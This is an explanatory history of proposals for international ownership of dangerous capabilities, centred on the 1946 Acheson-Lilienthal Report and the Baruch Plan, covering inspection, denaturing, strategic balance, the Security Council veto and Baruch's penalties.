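# International ownership of dangerous capabilities, from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan onward

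## What joint ownership means, and the situation in 1945 and 1946

International ownership of a dangerous capability means that several states, or a body acting for them, hold in common something that could do great harm if one state held it alone. The idea entered international politics in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the mines, plants and materials needed to make atomic bombs. The proposal failed, but governments and scholars have since returned to the idea for nuclear fuel in Western Europe, a NATO missile fleet, missile defence, the arsenal that the Soviet Union left behind and, recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Each time they faced the question of whether several states can own a capability that none of them trusts another to hold alone.

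The obvious alternative to joint ownership is a ban, which may be enough for some weapons. A ban works poorly when states also want the technology for electricity or medicine, and it makes no sense for a defence that protects people only while somebody operates it. In such cases somebody has to hold the technology, and the dispute is over who should hold it.

### Four powers that ownership joins together

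In everyday speech, an owner has a thing, keeps it, runs it and decides what to do with it. Between states, these powers are often divided. *Title* is legal ownership of a material, plant or weapon, whoever physically has it. *Custody* is physical possession, including the guards and the ground it stands on. *Operational control* is the practical ability to run a plant or fire a weapon. *Authority to use* is the agreed right to order use or to block it.

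Suppose an international company owns a uranium plant in country B. B's police guard the fence, and engineers from country C run the machines, which nobody in B knows how to do. The partners have agreed that no uranium leaves the site unless all of them consent. If B quarrels with the others, its police can close the gates the same day, leaving the company with only a claim for compensation in a court that has no troops to enforce its rulings. B may still gain little, because the machines will soon stop without C's engineers. But if the storeroom already holds enough finished material for a bomb, B can do without them, and the consent rule protects that material only while B's police obey it.

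*Pooled control* is a loose name for any arrangement in which several states share one or more of these powers. The term can mislead, because a treaty can give a dozen governments joint title to a plant while leaving it entirely under the host state's control. Each case should therefore be examined for who holds title and custody, who runs operations, who has authority to use the capability, and what would happen if the partners fell out.

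### Why fuel and bombs share a path

Chemical burning rearranges the electrons at the edge of atoms, while atomic energy comes from rearranging the nucleus, the core of the atom. The heaviest nuclei made atomic energy a practical source of power and explosives. When a neutron strikes certain of these nuclei, the nucleus splits (fission), releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This self-sustaining process is a chain reaction. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), the consultants who wrote the first American plan for international ownership, explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. This gave them some hope, because a government that wants a bomb must first get uranium. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but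 it can also yield explosive material if a fair amount of uranium is used to start the process.

Natural uranium will not explode. Only about seven atoms in a thousand are uranium-235, which splits readily, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. *Fissile material*, which can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, can be made from natural uranium in two ways. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. In 1946 the American enrichment plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They were enormous and used a great deal of electricity. The other way uses a reactor, called a "pile" in the 1940s, in which some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. The United States did this at Hanford, in Washington State. The Hiroshima bomb contained enriched uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb contained plutonium.

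A country that wants only electricity mines and refines the same ore as one that wants bombs, and needs much of the same equipment. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can keep enriching it until it is usable in a weapon, and a reactor that burns natural uranium for heat always makes plutonium as well. Barnard and colleagues called the peaceful and military developments "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Their list of dangerous activities covered prospecting for, mining and refining uranium, enriching it, running plutonium reactors and separation plants, and research on atomic explosives. A state that had only promised not to build bombs could lawfully do nearly all of this, and the consultants did not believe that inspection alone could make such a promise safe.

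### The veto in the Charter of 1945

Any international body for atomic energy would have to operate alongside the United Nations, whose founders signed its Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The Charter gave the Security Council the main responsibility for peace and security. The Council then had five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) and six elected ones. Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin had agreed on the Council's voting procedure at Yalta in February 1945.

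Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, each member of the Security Council had one vote. Procedural decisions needed any seven votes. All other decisions needed seven votes including those of the permanent members. This requirement, known as the veto, let one permanent member defeat a measure that the other ten members favoured. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or military action, so a permanent member can block such measures against itself. An amendment in force since 1965 enlarged the Council to fifteen members and raised the required votes from seven to nine (United Nations 2021), but it kept the veto.

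The states best placed to build a bomb could thus stop the Security Council from punishing anyone for building one. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan in June 1946, wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations, but the Soviet Union refused.

### How international control became policy

Proposals for some kind of joint control are older than the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations before an arms race began. His memorandum of July 1944 called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not work out how to verify compliance or what would happen to existing plants and raw materials.

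In September 1944 two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, took up the matter in a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They thought that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years and that no one could monopolise the raw materials. They proposed sharing the science with all countries, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections.

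In November 1945 Bush added a sequence of stages. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information and open basic research to foreign scientists. Inspection and a gradual exchange of facts about raw materials and plants would follow. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In December James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, adopted his department's version, which allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had earlier taken a harder line but changed his mind when he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets.

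As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise them, none of these early schemes would have transferred ownership. Nations would have kept their mines and plants, exchanged information and let inspectors in. International ownership of the dangerous steps was proposed only in March 1946, in the plan that Barnard and colleagues wrote for the State Department.

On 15 November 1945 President Truman read reporters an Agreed Declaration by the three governments that had worked on the bomb, with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, beside him (Truman Library 1945). The three leaders acknowledged that there was no adequate military defence against the new weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that would reciprocate. They would not share industrial know-how until someone had devised effective,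 enforceable safeguards, because military work depended "in large part, upon the same methods and processes" as peaceful work. They conceded that no safeguards could by themselves guarantee against a nation bent on aggression, but they proposed a United Nations commission.

The Soviet Union still had to agree, and Byrnes took the proposal to a meeting of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945. The British minister Addison (1945) told Australia in a cable, *Addison to Commonwealth Government*, that Byrnes's draft made the commission responsible to the General Assembly, where every member state has an equal vote and none has a veto. On 22 December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted the commission on condition that it be attached to the Security Council and work under the Council's direction, according to the State Department's *United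 States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945).

The ministers argued the point in the Kremlin the next day, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). Byrnes conceded that the commission would report to the Council but resisted the word "direction", fearing that someone would later claim the commission could not act without positive orders. Ernest Bevin, for Britain, worried that the public would think the industrial side of atomic energy had been forgotten, and he suggested that the Council might send instructions on security matters only. Molotov repeated that security was the heart of the subject and that the Charter had made security the Council's responsibility. The ministers broke off without agreement. The text the three governments later agreed on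 says that the Council *shall* issue directions, as Molotov wished, but only "in matters affecting security", as Bevin had suggested.

On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly founded the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) by its very first resolution, with 47 votes in favour and none against. The resolution, United Nations' *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, set the Commission four tasks in words that the drafters had taken almost unchanged from the Agreed Declaration. It was to make proposals

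- for exchanging basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- for controlling atomic energy to the extent necessary to ensure its use only for peaceful purposes;
- for eliminating atomic weapons, and all other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- for effective safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against states that cheated.

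The tasks do not include ownership, though "other means" left room for it. The work was to proceed in stages, and the text kept the strict wording from November, under which the successful completion of each stage builds the confidence needed for the next.

The Commission had one representative from each state on the Security Council, plus Canada when it was not on the Council. In 1946 it had twelve members: the five permanent members of the Council, Canada, and the six elected members (Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland). It could only make recommendations. Some delegations in the Assembly thought this membership too narrow. The United Nations' *Dix-septième séance plénière* (1946) records that the Philippine delegate said the Commission was practically the Security Council, and asked what the Assembly would think of a man who made himself into a commission and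 reported to himself. Byrnes had raised much the same objection with Molotov a month earlier.

Because of the Moscow bargain, the Commission's proposals would go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto. The Americans had kept a few matters out of the veto's reach. At Byrnes's request, the Council was to approve the Commission's rules as a procedural matter, so that no permanent member could hold up the work by refusing them. The Commission's reports would also become public unless the Council directed otherwise. If the Council treated secrecy as a matter of substance, a permanent member that wanted a report published could get its way by refusing to vote for secrecy.

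### The American monopoly and the Soviet project

While the diplomats drafted, only the United States had atomic bombs. It held title to the plants that made them, custody and operational control of those plants, and authority to use them. Byrnes told the Assembly that the work had cost $2 billion. The stockpile was small. Zaidi and Dafoe put it at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, writes that the government was trying to substitute the bomb for large numbers of troops while it sent its wartime army home.

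The Soviet Union had begun its own bomb project during the war and sped it up after Hiroshima. Officials in Washington could only guess how long it would take. Some Americans believed no other country could match their accumulated technical experience. Others answered that competent physicists everywhere knew the basic science and that a bomb required only ordinary modern industry. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, whose members included Bush and Conant, gave the example of a well-equipped nation that could arm itself within five years, but seriously doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could manage so intensive a programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. The date surprised most American intelligence and military planners, though Bush and Conant's 1944 guess had been closer.

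This imbalance shaped later arguments about pooling. The United States would be handing over bombs and working plants, while the Soviet Union would be handing over a project that had yet to produce a bomb. Each side therefore saw a trap in any timetable that required it to move first, and the longer the talks lasted, the less the American monopoly would be worth as a bargaining asset. Byrnes had appointed Acheson's committee on 7 January 1946, before the Assembly voted, to study the controls and safeguards "necessary to protect this Government" in the coming negotiations.

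## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report: an authority that would own the dangerous steps

At its first meeting, on 14 January 1946, Acheson's committee concluded that it could not study safeguards apart from a plan, and that other governments would expect the United States to offer one. Nine days later it appointed five consultants to work one out. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

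The five worked on little else for more than seven weeks. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioned scientists, engineers and geologists. At first they expected only to list alternatives, with the strengths and limits of each, and to recommend none. They wrote in their report that they had been "far apart at the outset" but agreed within a month on the essentials of a plan. They credited patient study of the facts, and thought others who did the same might well agree too.

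That was optimistic. All five were Americans with access to secret material, and one of them, Oppenheimer, knew the physics far better than the rest. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls him the report's primary author. Soviet officials would have neither access to that material nor someone like Oppenheimer to teach them.

The consultants finished their report on 16 March, and the State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as policy. It soon became known by the names of the two chairmen. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is an online transcription.

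### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants began with the idea most people had in 1945, a treaty outlawing the bomb with inspectors to enforce it. They concluded unanimously that such a system offered "no prospect of security".

Some of their reasons were technical. Several routes lead from ore to explosive, and inspectors would have to watch every stage of each because no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own. They would also have to know the work as well as the people doing it, and a body that only inspected would fall behind the science. An operator who found a new way to enrich uranium could keep it secret, and inspectors would hardly know to look for that kind of factory.

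The human difficulties troubled the consultants more. Gaseous diffusion, one of the enrichment methods in use at Oak Ridge, forces a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly more easily. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that one diffusion plant under national management would need 300 inspectors to give any real hope of catching diversion. The inspectors would check accounts and gauges, question staff of every rank, and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would also learn industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that able scientists would take the job, since hunting for bad faith gave inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

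The consultants thought national rivalry would ruin an inspection system even if the staffing problem were solved. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat as well, even if it signed honestly. They expected competition for uranium to be far fiercer than the existing competition for oil. Every inspection would cast doubt on the host government's good faith in front of its own citizens, and sooner or later an official would obstruct or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it.

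The consultants did not explain how they reached the figure of 300, so it is weak evidence, but the argument from rivalry does not depend on it. They saw some use in inspection but thought it would fail as long as governments could lawfully run the same mines and plants that a bomb programme needs. They therefore looked for a way to reduce what inspectors had to inspect.

### The warning signal

Their solution changed what an inspector has to prove. The argument goes as follows.

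1. A state that wants a bomb must get uranium, and must then either enrich it or make plutonium from it in a reactor.
2. If a treaty bans only the bomb, mines and reactors remain lawful for everyone. An inspector who finds a mine has found nothing wrong. He has to show that somebody means to put the ore into a weapon, and by the time he can show it the weapon may be close.
3. Suppose instead that a treaty gives one international body, the Atomic Development Authority, the sole right to mine uranium, enrich it and make plutonium.
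4. A national mine is then illegal whatever its owner intends, and so is a national plutonium reactor, or any move towards building one.
5. An inspector who finds such a mine or reactor can report a violation the same day, and nobody has to argue about motives.

The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". Interference with one of the Authority's plants would be at least as clear a signal. Similarly, possession of plates for printing banknotes is enough for police to act, because only the mint has a lawful use for them.

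The rule also makes a secret programme harder to hide. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a determined government might conceal a single site with camouflage or in a remote place. But a programme large enough to threaten anyone needs mines, refineries, big plants and a great deal of electricity. Under the plan, nearly every one of these facilities would be a violation by itself, so the Authority would need to find only one to catch the government cheating.

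The argument is about detecting violations. Catching a government with an illegal mine would not remove the mine, and the consultants said only that other nations should have time to take "appropriate action", alone or together.

The argument also assumes that illegal facilities are easy to spot. The consultants thought that enrichment plants would probably always be as large as those at Oak Ridge, though they added that this was not a law of nature. Gas centrifuges later made it possible to build much smaller enrichment plants that used less power.

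Mining was also a weak point. The consultants relied on geologists who believed that rich deposits occur only under very special conditions, so surveyors would need access only to limited areas. By the 1950s, according to Summerscales, uranium had proved more abundant than expected, and control of the mines no longer looked workable. This would not have destroyed the scheme, because ore is useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it or puts it through a reactor. But the first reliable sign of a secret programme would have come later, leaving other governments less time to respond.

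### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants wanted the Authority to monopolize only the activities that could help to make a bomb. Owning everything atomic would have removed the need to separate dangerous activities from safe ones, but they wrote, in a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, that a complete monopoly "would be hard to live under". They thought it would upset industry, invite deceit and eventually lose public support. The Authority might also become inbred if nobody outside it worked in the field.

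The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if, as it stood or with subtle alterations, it solved one of the three main problems of making atomic weapons: getting the raw materials, producing fissile material of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever the operator wanted.

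| Activity | Class in 1946 | Who would run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry | Safe | Anyone | No use in a weapon |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | Nations and private bodies, under licence | Too little material, and too little power to make more |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Safe, but marginal | Nations and private bodies, under licence, with frequent visits | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |
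| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enrichment of uranium | Dangerous | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Plutonium reactors and the plants that separate the plutonium | Dangerous | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority | Leads directly to weapons |

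The safe activities would depend on the dangerous ones, because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel for a licensed reactor. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from dangerous ones, so the Authority would own about half of any large atomic power industry. They expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to change, and thought an international agency that could not keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence.

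### Denaturing

The "safe" label for power reactors depended on denaturing, which spoils fissile material for bombs but leaves it usable as fuel. Denaturing mixes in another isotope of the same element. Ordinary chemical processes cannot separate the two, because isotopes differ in weight but behave alike chemically. Uranium-238 can dilute uranium-235. For plutonium the natural candidate is plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. These can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before most of the material has reacted.

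*Time* magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. The consultants had written more cautiously that denatured material would not make an effective bomb by any method then known, and that removing the denaturant would require complex plants, though smaller than Oak Ridge. If a government diverted the material from one power reactor, it might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

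The public took this for a stronger promise, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project and a member of Acheson's committee, called together the project's leading scientists to clarify the matter. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April, with twelve signatories, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plants. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, they wrote, it would be unwise to count on even one year. They added that for some materials denaturing would make a bomb much weaker but not impossible, and that a system relying on denaturing alone would not be safe. Denaturing would therefore gain time only if the Authority's monopoly of enrichment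 was already working.

Plutonium proved to be the worse case. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used ...* (Jones 2013) recounts that in 1962 the United States successfully tested a weapon made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of plutonium-240, and declassified the fact in 1977. The government gave the yield only as less than 20 kilotons and released few other details, so people still argue about what it tested. *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones 2018) argues that early detonation is no obstacle to powerful and reliable weapons. Alexander DeVolpi, in a 2015 American Physical Society newsletter, holds that plutonium that has spent long enough in a reactor is, for practical purposes, demilitarised.

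Much of this dispute concerns how good a weapon such plutonium makes. The 1946 plan needed a stronger assurance than either side offers, because the Authority was to lease denatured plutonium to governments on the understanding that it was safe. If a government can make even a poor bomb from it without first separating the isotopes, there is no delay of two or three years.

Denaturing has proved more effective for uranium, since a state must still enrich denatured uranium before it can make a bomb. But the uranium-238 mixed into the fuel produces some plutonium as the reactor runs. The consultants tried to prevent this by barring "additional" uranium from safe reactors, which overlooks the uranium-238 already in the fuel. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of course slides on the report, moves nuclear power plants to the category "not so safe". The Authority would probably have had to reclassify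 them too, and to take over or closely supervise much of the power industry that the consultants had hoped to leave in national hands.

### What later research says about separating the two uses

Denaturing was an attempt to separate peaceful from military uses by engineering. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how much such separability matters for arms control in general. It rates 24 weapon technologies in 29 historical episodes on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Outsiders who cannot tell the uses apart need closer inspection to catch cheating, but if the technology is widely used, that inspection also exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty.

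Rockets show that civilian and military technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused the inspections needed to tell them apart. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets still launched from large, well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

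Prospects for agreement were worst where a technology was widely integrated and its military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish, as with drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in that group, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed because of its verification problems. Nuclear technology's military and civilian uses are also hard to distinguish, but it is confined to a few expensive sites and specialised uses. They think this explains why governments accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about their other military forces and saw some advantage in letting Moscow check that they were not building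 a bomb.

On this evidence, the consultants overstated how intolerable inspection would be, at least for nuclear plants. But governments can accept inspection without it providing the security the consultants wanted. The treaty's inspectors check plants that governments may lawfully own, including enrichment plants, and Barnard and colleagues thought that arrangement was unsafe.

The study also suggests where joint ownership might be practical, though it examined limits on weapons rather than international owners, and some of its groups contain only a handful of cases. Ownership is manageable if the dangerous steps take place in a few plants that do little else. If a technology is used throughout the economy, as Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to be, the owner would have to take over a great deal of ordinary industry, and all the consultants' objections to a complete monopoly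 would apply.

### Title, leases and access

The Authority would be an agency of the United Nations with its own charter and an international staff. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and do all the mining and refining itself. It would also own and run the enrichment plants, plutonium reactors and stockpiles.

The Authority would also keep ownership of fissile material that had left its plants. A government that wanted a research reactor or a power station would submit the design, obtain a licence and lease denatured fuel. The Authority would deal with governments, and private firms and universities would get reactors through their governments. A licensed power reactor must have no place to insert fresh uranium or thorium, and any iron or lead structure must be impossible to remove, so that nobody could secretly replace it with uranium.

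The lease would give the Authority a landlord's right to enter and look at its property. Scientists from the Authority would visit research reactors both as colleagues and as inspectors. Its engineers would often visit power stations, perhaps mainly to give advice. Barnard and colleagues expected such visitors to learn more than formal inspectors could, and they planned large-scale inspection only for raw materials. Because the Authority would build and run plants itself, its staff would know the field at least as well as anyone they visited. It could also choose sites, layouts and accounting methods that made theft easy to notice.

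Research on atomic explosives went to the Authority for a similar reason. The consultants thought the development of atomic weapons was at an early stage. A ban on further study would be hard to enforce, and it would leave the Authority ignorant of new dangers, such as a bomb made from a material everyone had classed as safe. They would not leave the research to rival governments either. The drawback was that scientists of many nationalities would learn to design bombs and would one day go home. The consultants accepted this because their plan relied on control of the material for protection, and they did not believe that secrecy could protect anyone for long.

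Illegal work might still go on in places where the Authority had leased no material and had no right to survey. The consultants sketched a procedure for these cases but admitted that it needed more thought. The Authority would present enough evidence to justify its suspicion to an outside body, such as the International Court, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. If the evidence satisfied the Court, the Court could ask the government concerned to admit the Authority's staff. Requiring evidence gave governments some protection against unfounded searches. The consultants did not say whether a refusal would itself count as a violation, and they set no time limit for a reply, so a government with something to hide would have delayed.

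### Strategic balance

The Authority would thus have owned and run the dangerous plants. Guarding them would have been harder, because every plant would stand on some country's soil. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be little more than a token against the host country's army.

The consultants proposed to deal with seizure by spreading the plants among countries. The charter would fix a plan for distributing the Authority's plants and stockpiles to keep a strategic balance among nations. Strategic needs would decide which countries received dangerous plants, and each host could then choose the site that best suited its economy. If one government seized the plants on its soil, other governments could seize similar plants on theirs. The consultants considered this the real protection. They wanted a nation such as the United States to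 be relatively secure even if the plan collapsed.

The scheme also depended on a seizure being slow to yield weapons. In the full text on Atomic Archive, the consultants estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as economics and engineering allowed, and would denature or dilute what it could. A seizure would then give no immediate military advantage and would alarm everyone at once.

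In a hypothetical case, five countries, A to E, each have one identical plant that could supply ten bombs a year after being seized. Any two countries are evenly matched. But if A, B, C and D are allies and E is alone, the allies can make forty bombs a year to E's ten, whichever side seizes its plants first and prompts the other to do the same. This kind of balance strongly deters E from seizing its plant but does not protect E from the allies.

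Suppose the Authority corrects this by giving E four plants and leaving each ally with one. The two sides now have forty bombs each, but E has four times as many as any single ally, and A has to trust that the others will stand by it. If D changes sides, E and D together have fifty against thirty. No distribution can make both the five countries and the two sides equal. If each country has *x* plants, the alliance has 4*x* and E has *x*, and these are equal only when *x* is zero. The Authority also can't rebalance quickly when alliances shift, because plants take years to build and a government can change allies in a week.

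The consultants wrote about balance among nations but did not name any host countries. If the hosts had been the five permanent members of the Security Council, the Soviet Union would have had good reason to see itself as E.

Equal plants would not give countries equal chances. A country whose engineers had already built bombs would get more from a seized plant than one whose engineers had not, and a country with no plant to seize would depend on its friends. If everybody expects the first seizure to start a race, a government that fears one also has a reason to seize its plant first and gain days or weeks over the others, a danger the consultants did not discuss. Small stocks reduce this advantage but do not remove it.

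### The transition

In 1946 every working plant was in the United States, so a balance among nations was a distant goal. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report separated the steps that had to follow a certain order for the plan to work from those whose timing governments could settle by bargaining. Control of raw materials had to come first. Early on, the Authority would also set up laboratories, release tracers for research and perhaps keep an account of what the American plants produced. Governments could negotiate when the Authority would take over Oak Ridge and Hanford, when it would build plants elsewhere, and what would happen to Los Alamos.

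The consultants treated knowledge differently from plants because nobody can take back a formula once it is out. They proposed to release information only as the work required it. Delegates to the UNAEC would need some theory, mostly about peaceful uses, to judge the proposals. The Authority would need more once it existed, then industrial know-how when it began to run plants, and the design of the bomb only when it took up research on explosives.

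Acheson's committee estimated how much time the initial release of information might save another nation. A nation that could otherwise arm itself in five years might save as much as one year, and a nation on a much slower programme would save little. The consultants were less willing to give a number. They did not know how far any rival had got, so they thought it conceivable that disclosure would save a rival a year or so, or that it would save nothing significant. They expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years whatever Washington did.

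The Acheson-Lilienthal Report set no date for the end of American bomb production. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the United States would have to stop at some stage, but not when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. Meanwhile the plants would remain on American soil. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position".

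This was meant to reassure Americans, but it gave other governments cause for alarm. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and accept international control of its uranium near the start, while the United States went on making bombs until some unspecified date. The Soviet side could reasonably ask what it would have left to bargain with if the Americans never reached the last stage. The consultants replied, in effect, that timing affected whether governments would accept the plan, not whether it would work, so diplomats should settle it. Timing did not affect how the plan would operate, but the plan still needed governments to agree to it.

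### Bombs and decisions

Barnard and colleagues said only that no nation would legally own the existing bombs once the plan was in full operation. They listed the American stockpile among the things that governments would have to discontinue or transfer to the Authority, without saying which applied to it. If the United States dismantled the bombs, the plan would amount to disarmament with a common fuel industry. If it handed them over, the Authority would become an armed body, and somebody would have to decide where to keep the weapons, who would guard them and who could order their use. The year of delay after a seizure would not apply to a finished bomb, which a host government could use as soon as it had overcome the guards and any locks.

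The consultants also left open how the Authority would make decisions. They did not say who would appoint its directors, how the directors would vote or how many votes it would take to move a plant from one country to another. They saw that someone would have to decide when an activity had become dangerous, and that this might be the individual nations, a United Nations organ or the Authority's own officials, but they left that choice to whoever wrote the charter. This was understandable, since other governments would hardly have accepted a finished constitution from Washington. But several of their safeguards depend on these rules. The Authority would have to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous activities, and a country that could delay a decision could carry on with an activity after it had become dangerous.

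The Acheson-Lilienthal Report suggested that some organ of the United Nations, "perhaps the Security Council itself", oversee the Authority, and compared this to congressional committees' oversight of American agencies. But permanent members of the Council, unlike members of a congressional committee, have a veto, so one of them could have seized a plant on its own soil and then vetoed the response. The report never mentioned this problem, which Baruch made the centre of his revision three months later.

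## The Baruch Plan: punishment without a veto

On 18 March 1946 President Truman named Bernard Baruch the American representative on the UNAEC. The letter sending Byrnes the consultants' plan, the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), is dated the day before. Baruch was a financier in his mid-seventies who had made a fortune on Wall Street and advised presidents of both parties. He had taken no part in writing the plan.

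Truman chose Baruch largely to reassure Congress, where many members feared the administration would give away atomic secrets. Wu writes that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing. In return, Baruch assured the committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without Congress's consent. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman soon regretted the appointment.

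Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report ten days later, because the public might take it for settled policy and him for a "messenger boy". He insisted that Truman and Byrnes consider his views, and he and Truman later gave different accounts of how much power this had given him. He asked Acheson's committee and the five consultants to stay on as advisers, but they declined, partly because they wanted to remain free to oppose him. Baruch relied instead on associates from business, among them the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Hancock thought that scientists brought the inflexibility of their subject into politics.

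The published report still limited what Baruch could change. OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes him as "boxed in" by it. He first wanted to widen the plan to cover all weapons, which Byrnes called "a serious mistake". Wu suggests that after losing that argument, Baruch looked for the most secure control of atomic energy he could get, which meant punishing violators.

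The consultants had left punishment out, which OSTI explains as a wish not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu adds that Conant had told them at the outset to leave sanctions to the Security Council. When Baruch's team proposed penalties, Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed them, apparently because they thought penalties were unworkable. Baruch's side answered that without penalties the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could provide absolute security. Baruch also consulted the heads of the armed services. General Spaatz supported penalties, while General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that they would be effective or acceptable. Truman approved the penalties and their exemption from the veto, and Baruch presented the plan at the Commission's opening session on 14 June 1946.

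### What Baruch kept and what he changed

Much of Baruch's speech restated the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The two differed on who would own the mines and plants and on what would happen to a government that broke the rules.

| Matter | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch's speech, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities in general | The Authority owns and runs them | "Managerial control or ownership" by the Authority |
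| Uranium and thorium | The Authority owns or leases useful deposits and does all mining and refining | The Authority has "dominion" over supplies, and the form of control may vary between deposits |
| Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority has complete managerial control and owns the product |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority alone | The Authority alone |
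| Location of plants | A strategic balance among nations | Plants spread throughout the world |
| Safe activities | Nations and private bodies, under licence, with denatured fuel on lease | Much the same, with a warning that the public had overestimated denaturing |
| Existing bombs | Nations give them up, by a method left open | Disposal under the terms of the treaty |
| Penalties | None | Penalties for five offences |
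| Veto | Not discussed | No veto to protect violators |

Baruch's wording would have let a government or company keep title to a plant while the Authority ran it and owned the fissile material it produced. This change from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have made little difference in a dispute between the partners, because the host country would have had custody of the plant under either text.

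The change mattered more for mines. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch shifted mining and refining to private industry, perhaps to preserve the industry's independence. His speech gives some support to this reading, since he asked for as little interference as possible with "the present private, corporate and state relationships". But he left open who would control the mines, saying that this would depend on the geology and economics of different deposits. The Authority might therefore have owned one mine and licensed a company to run another.

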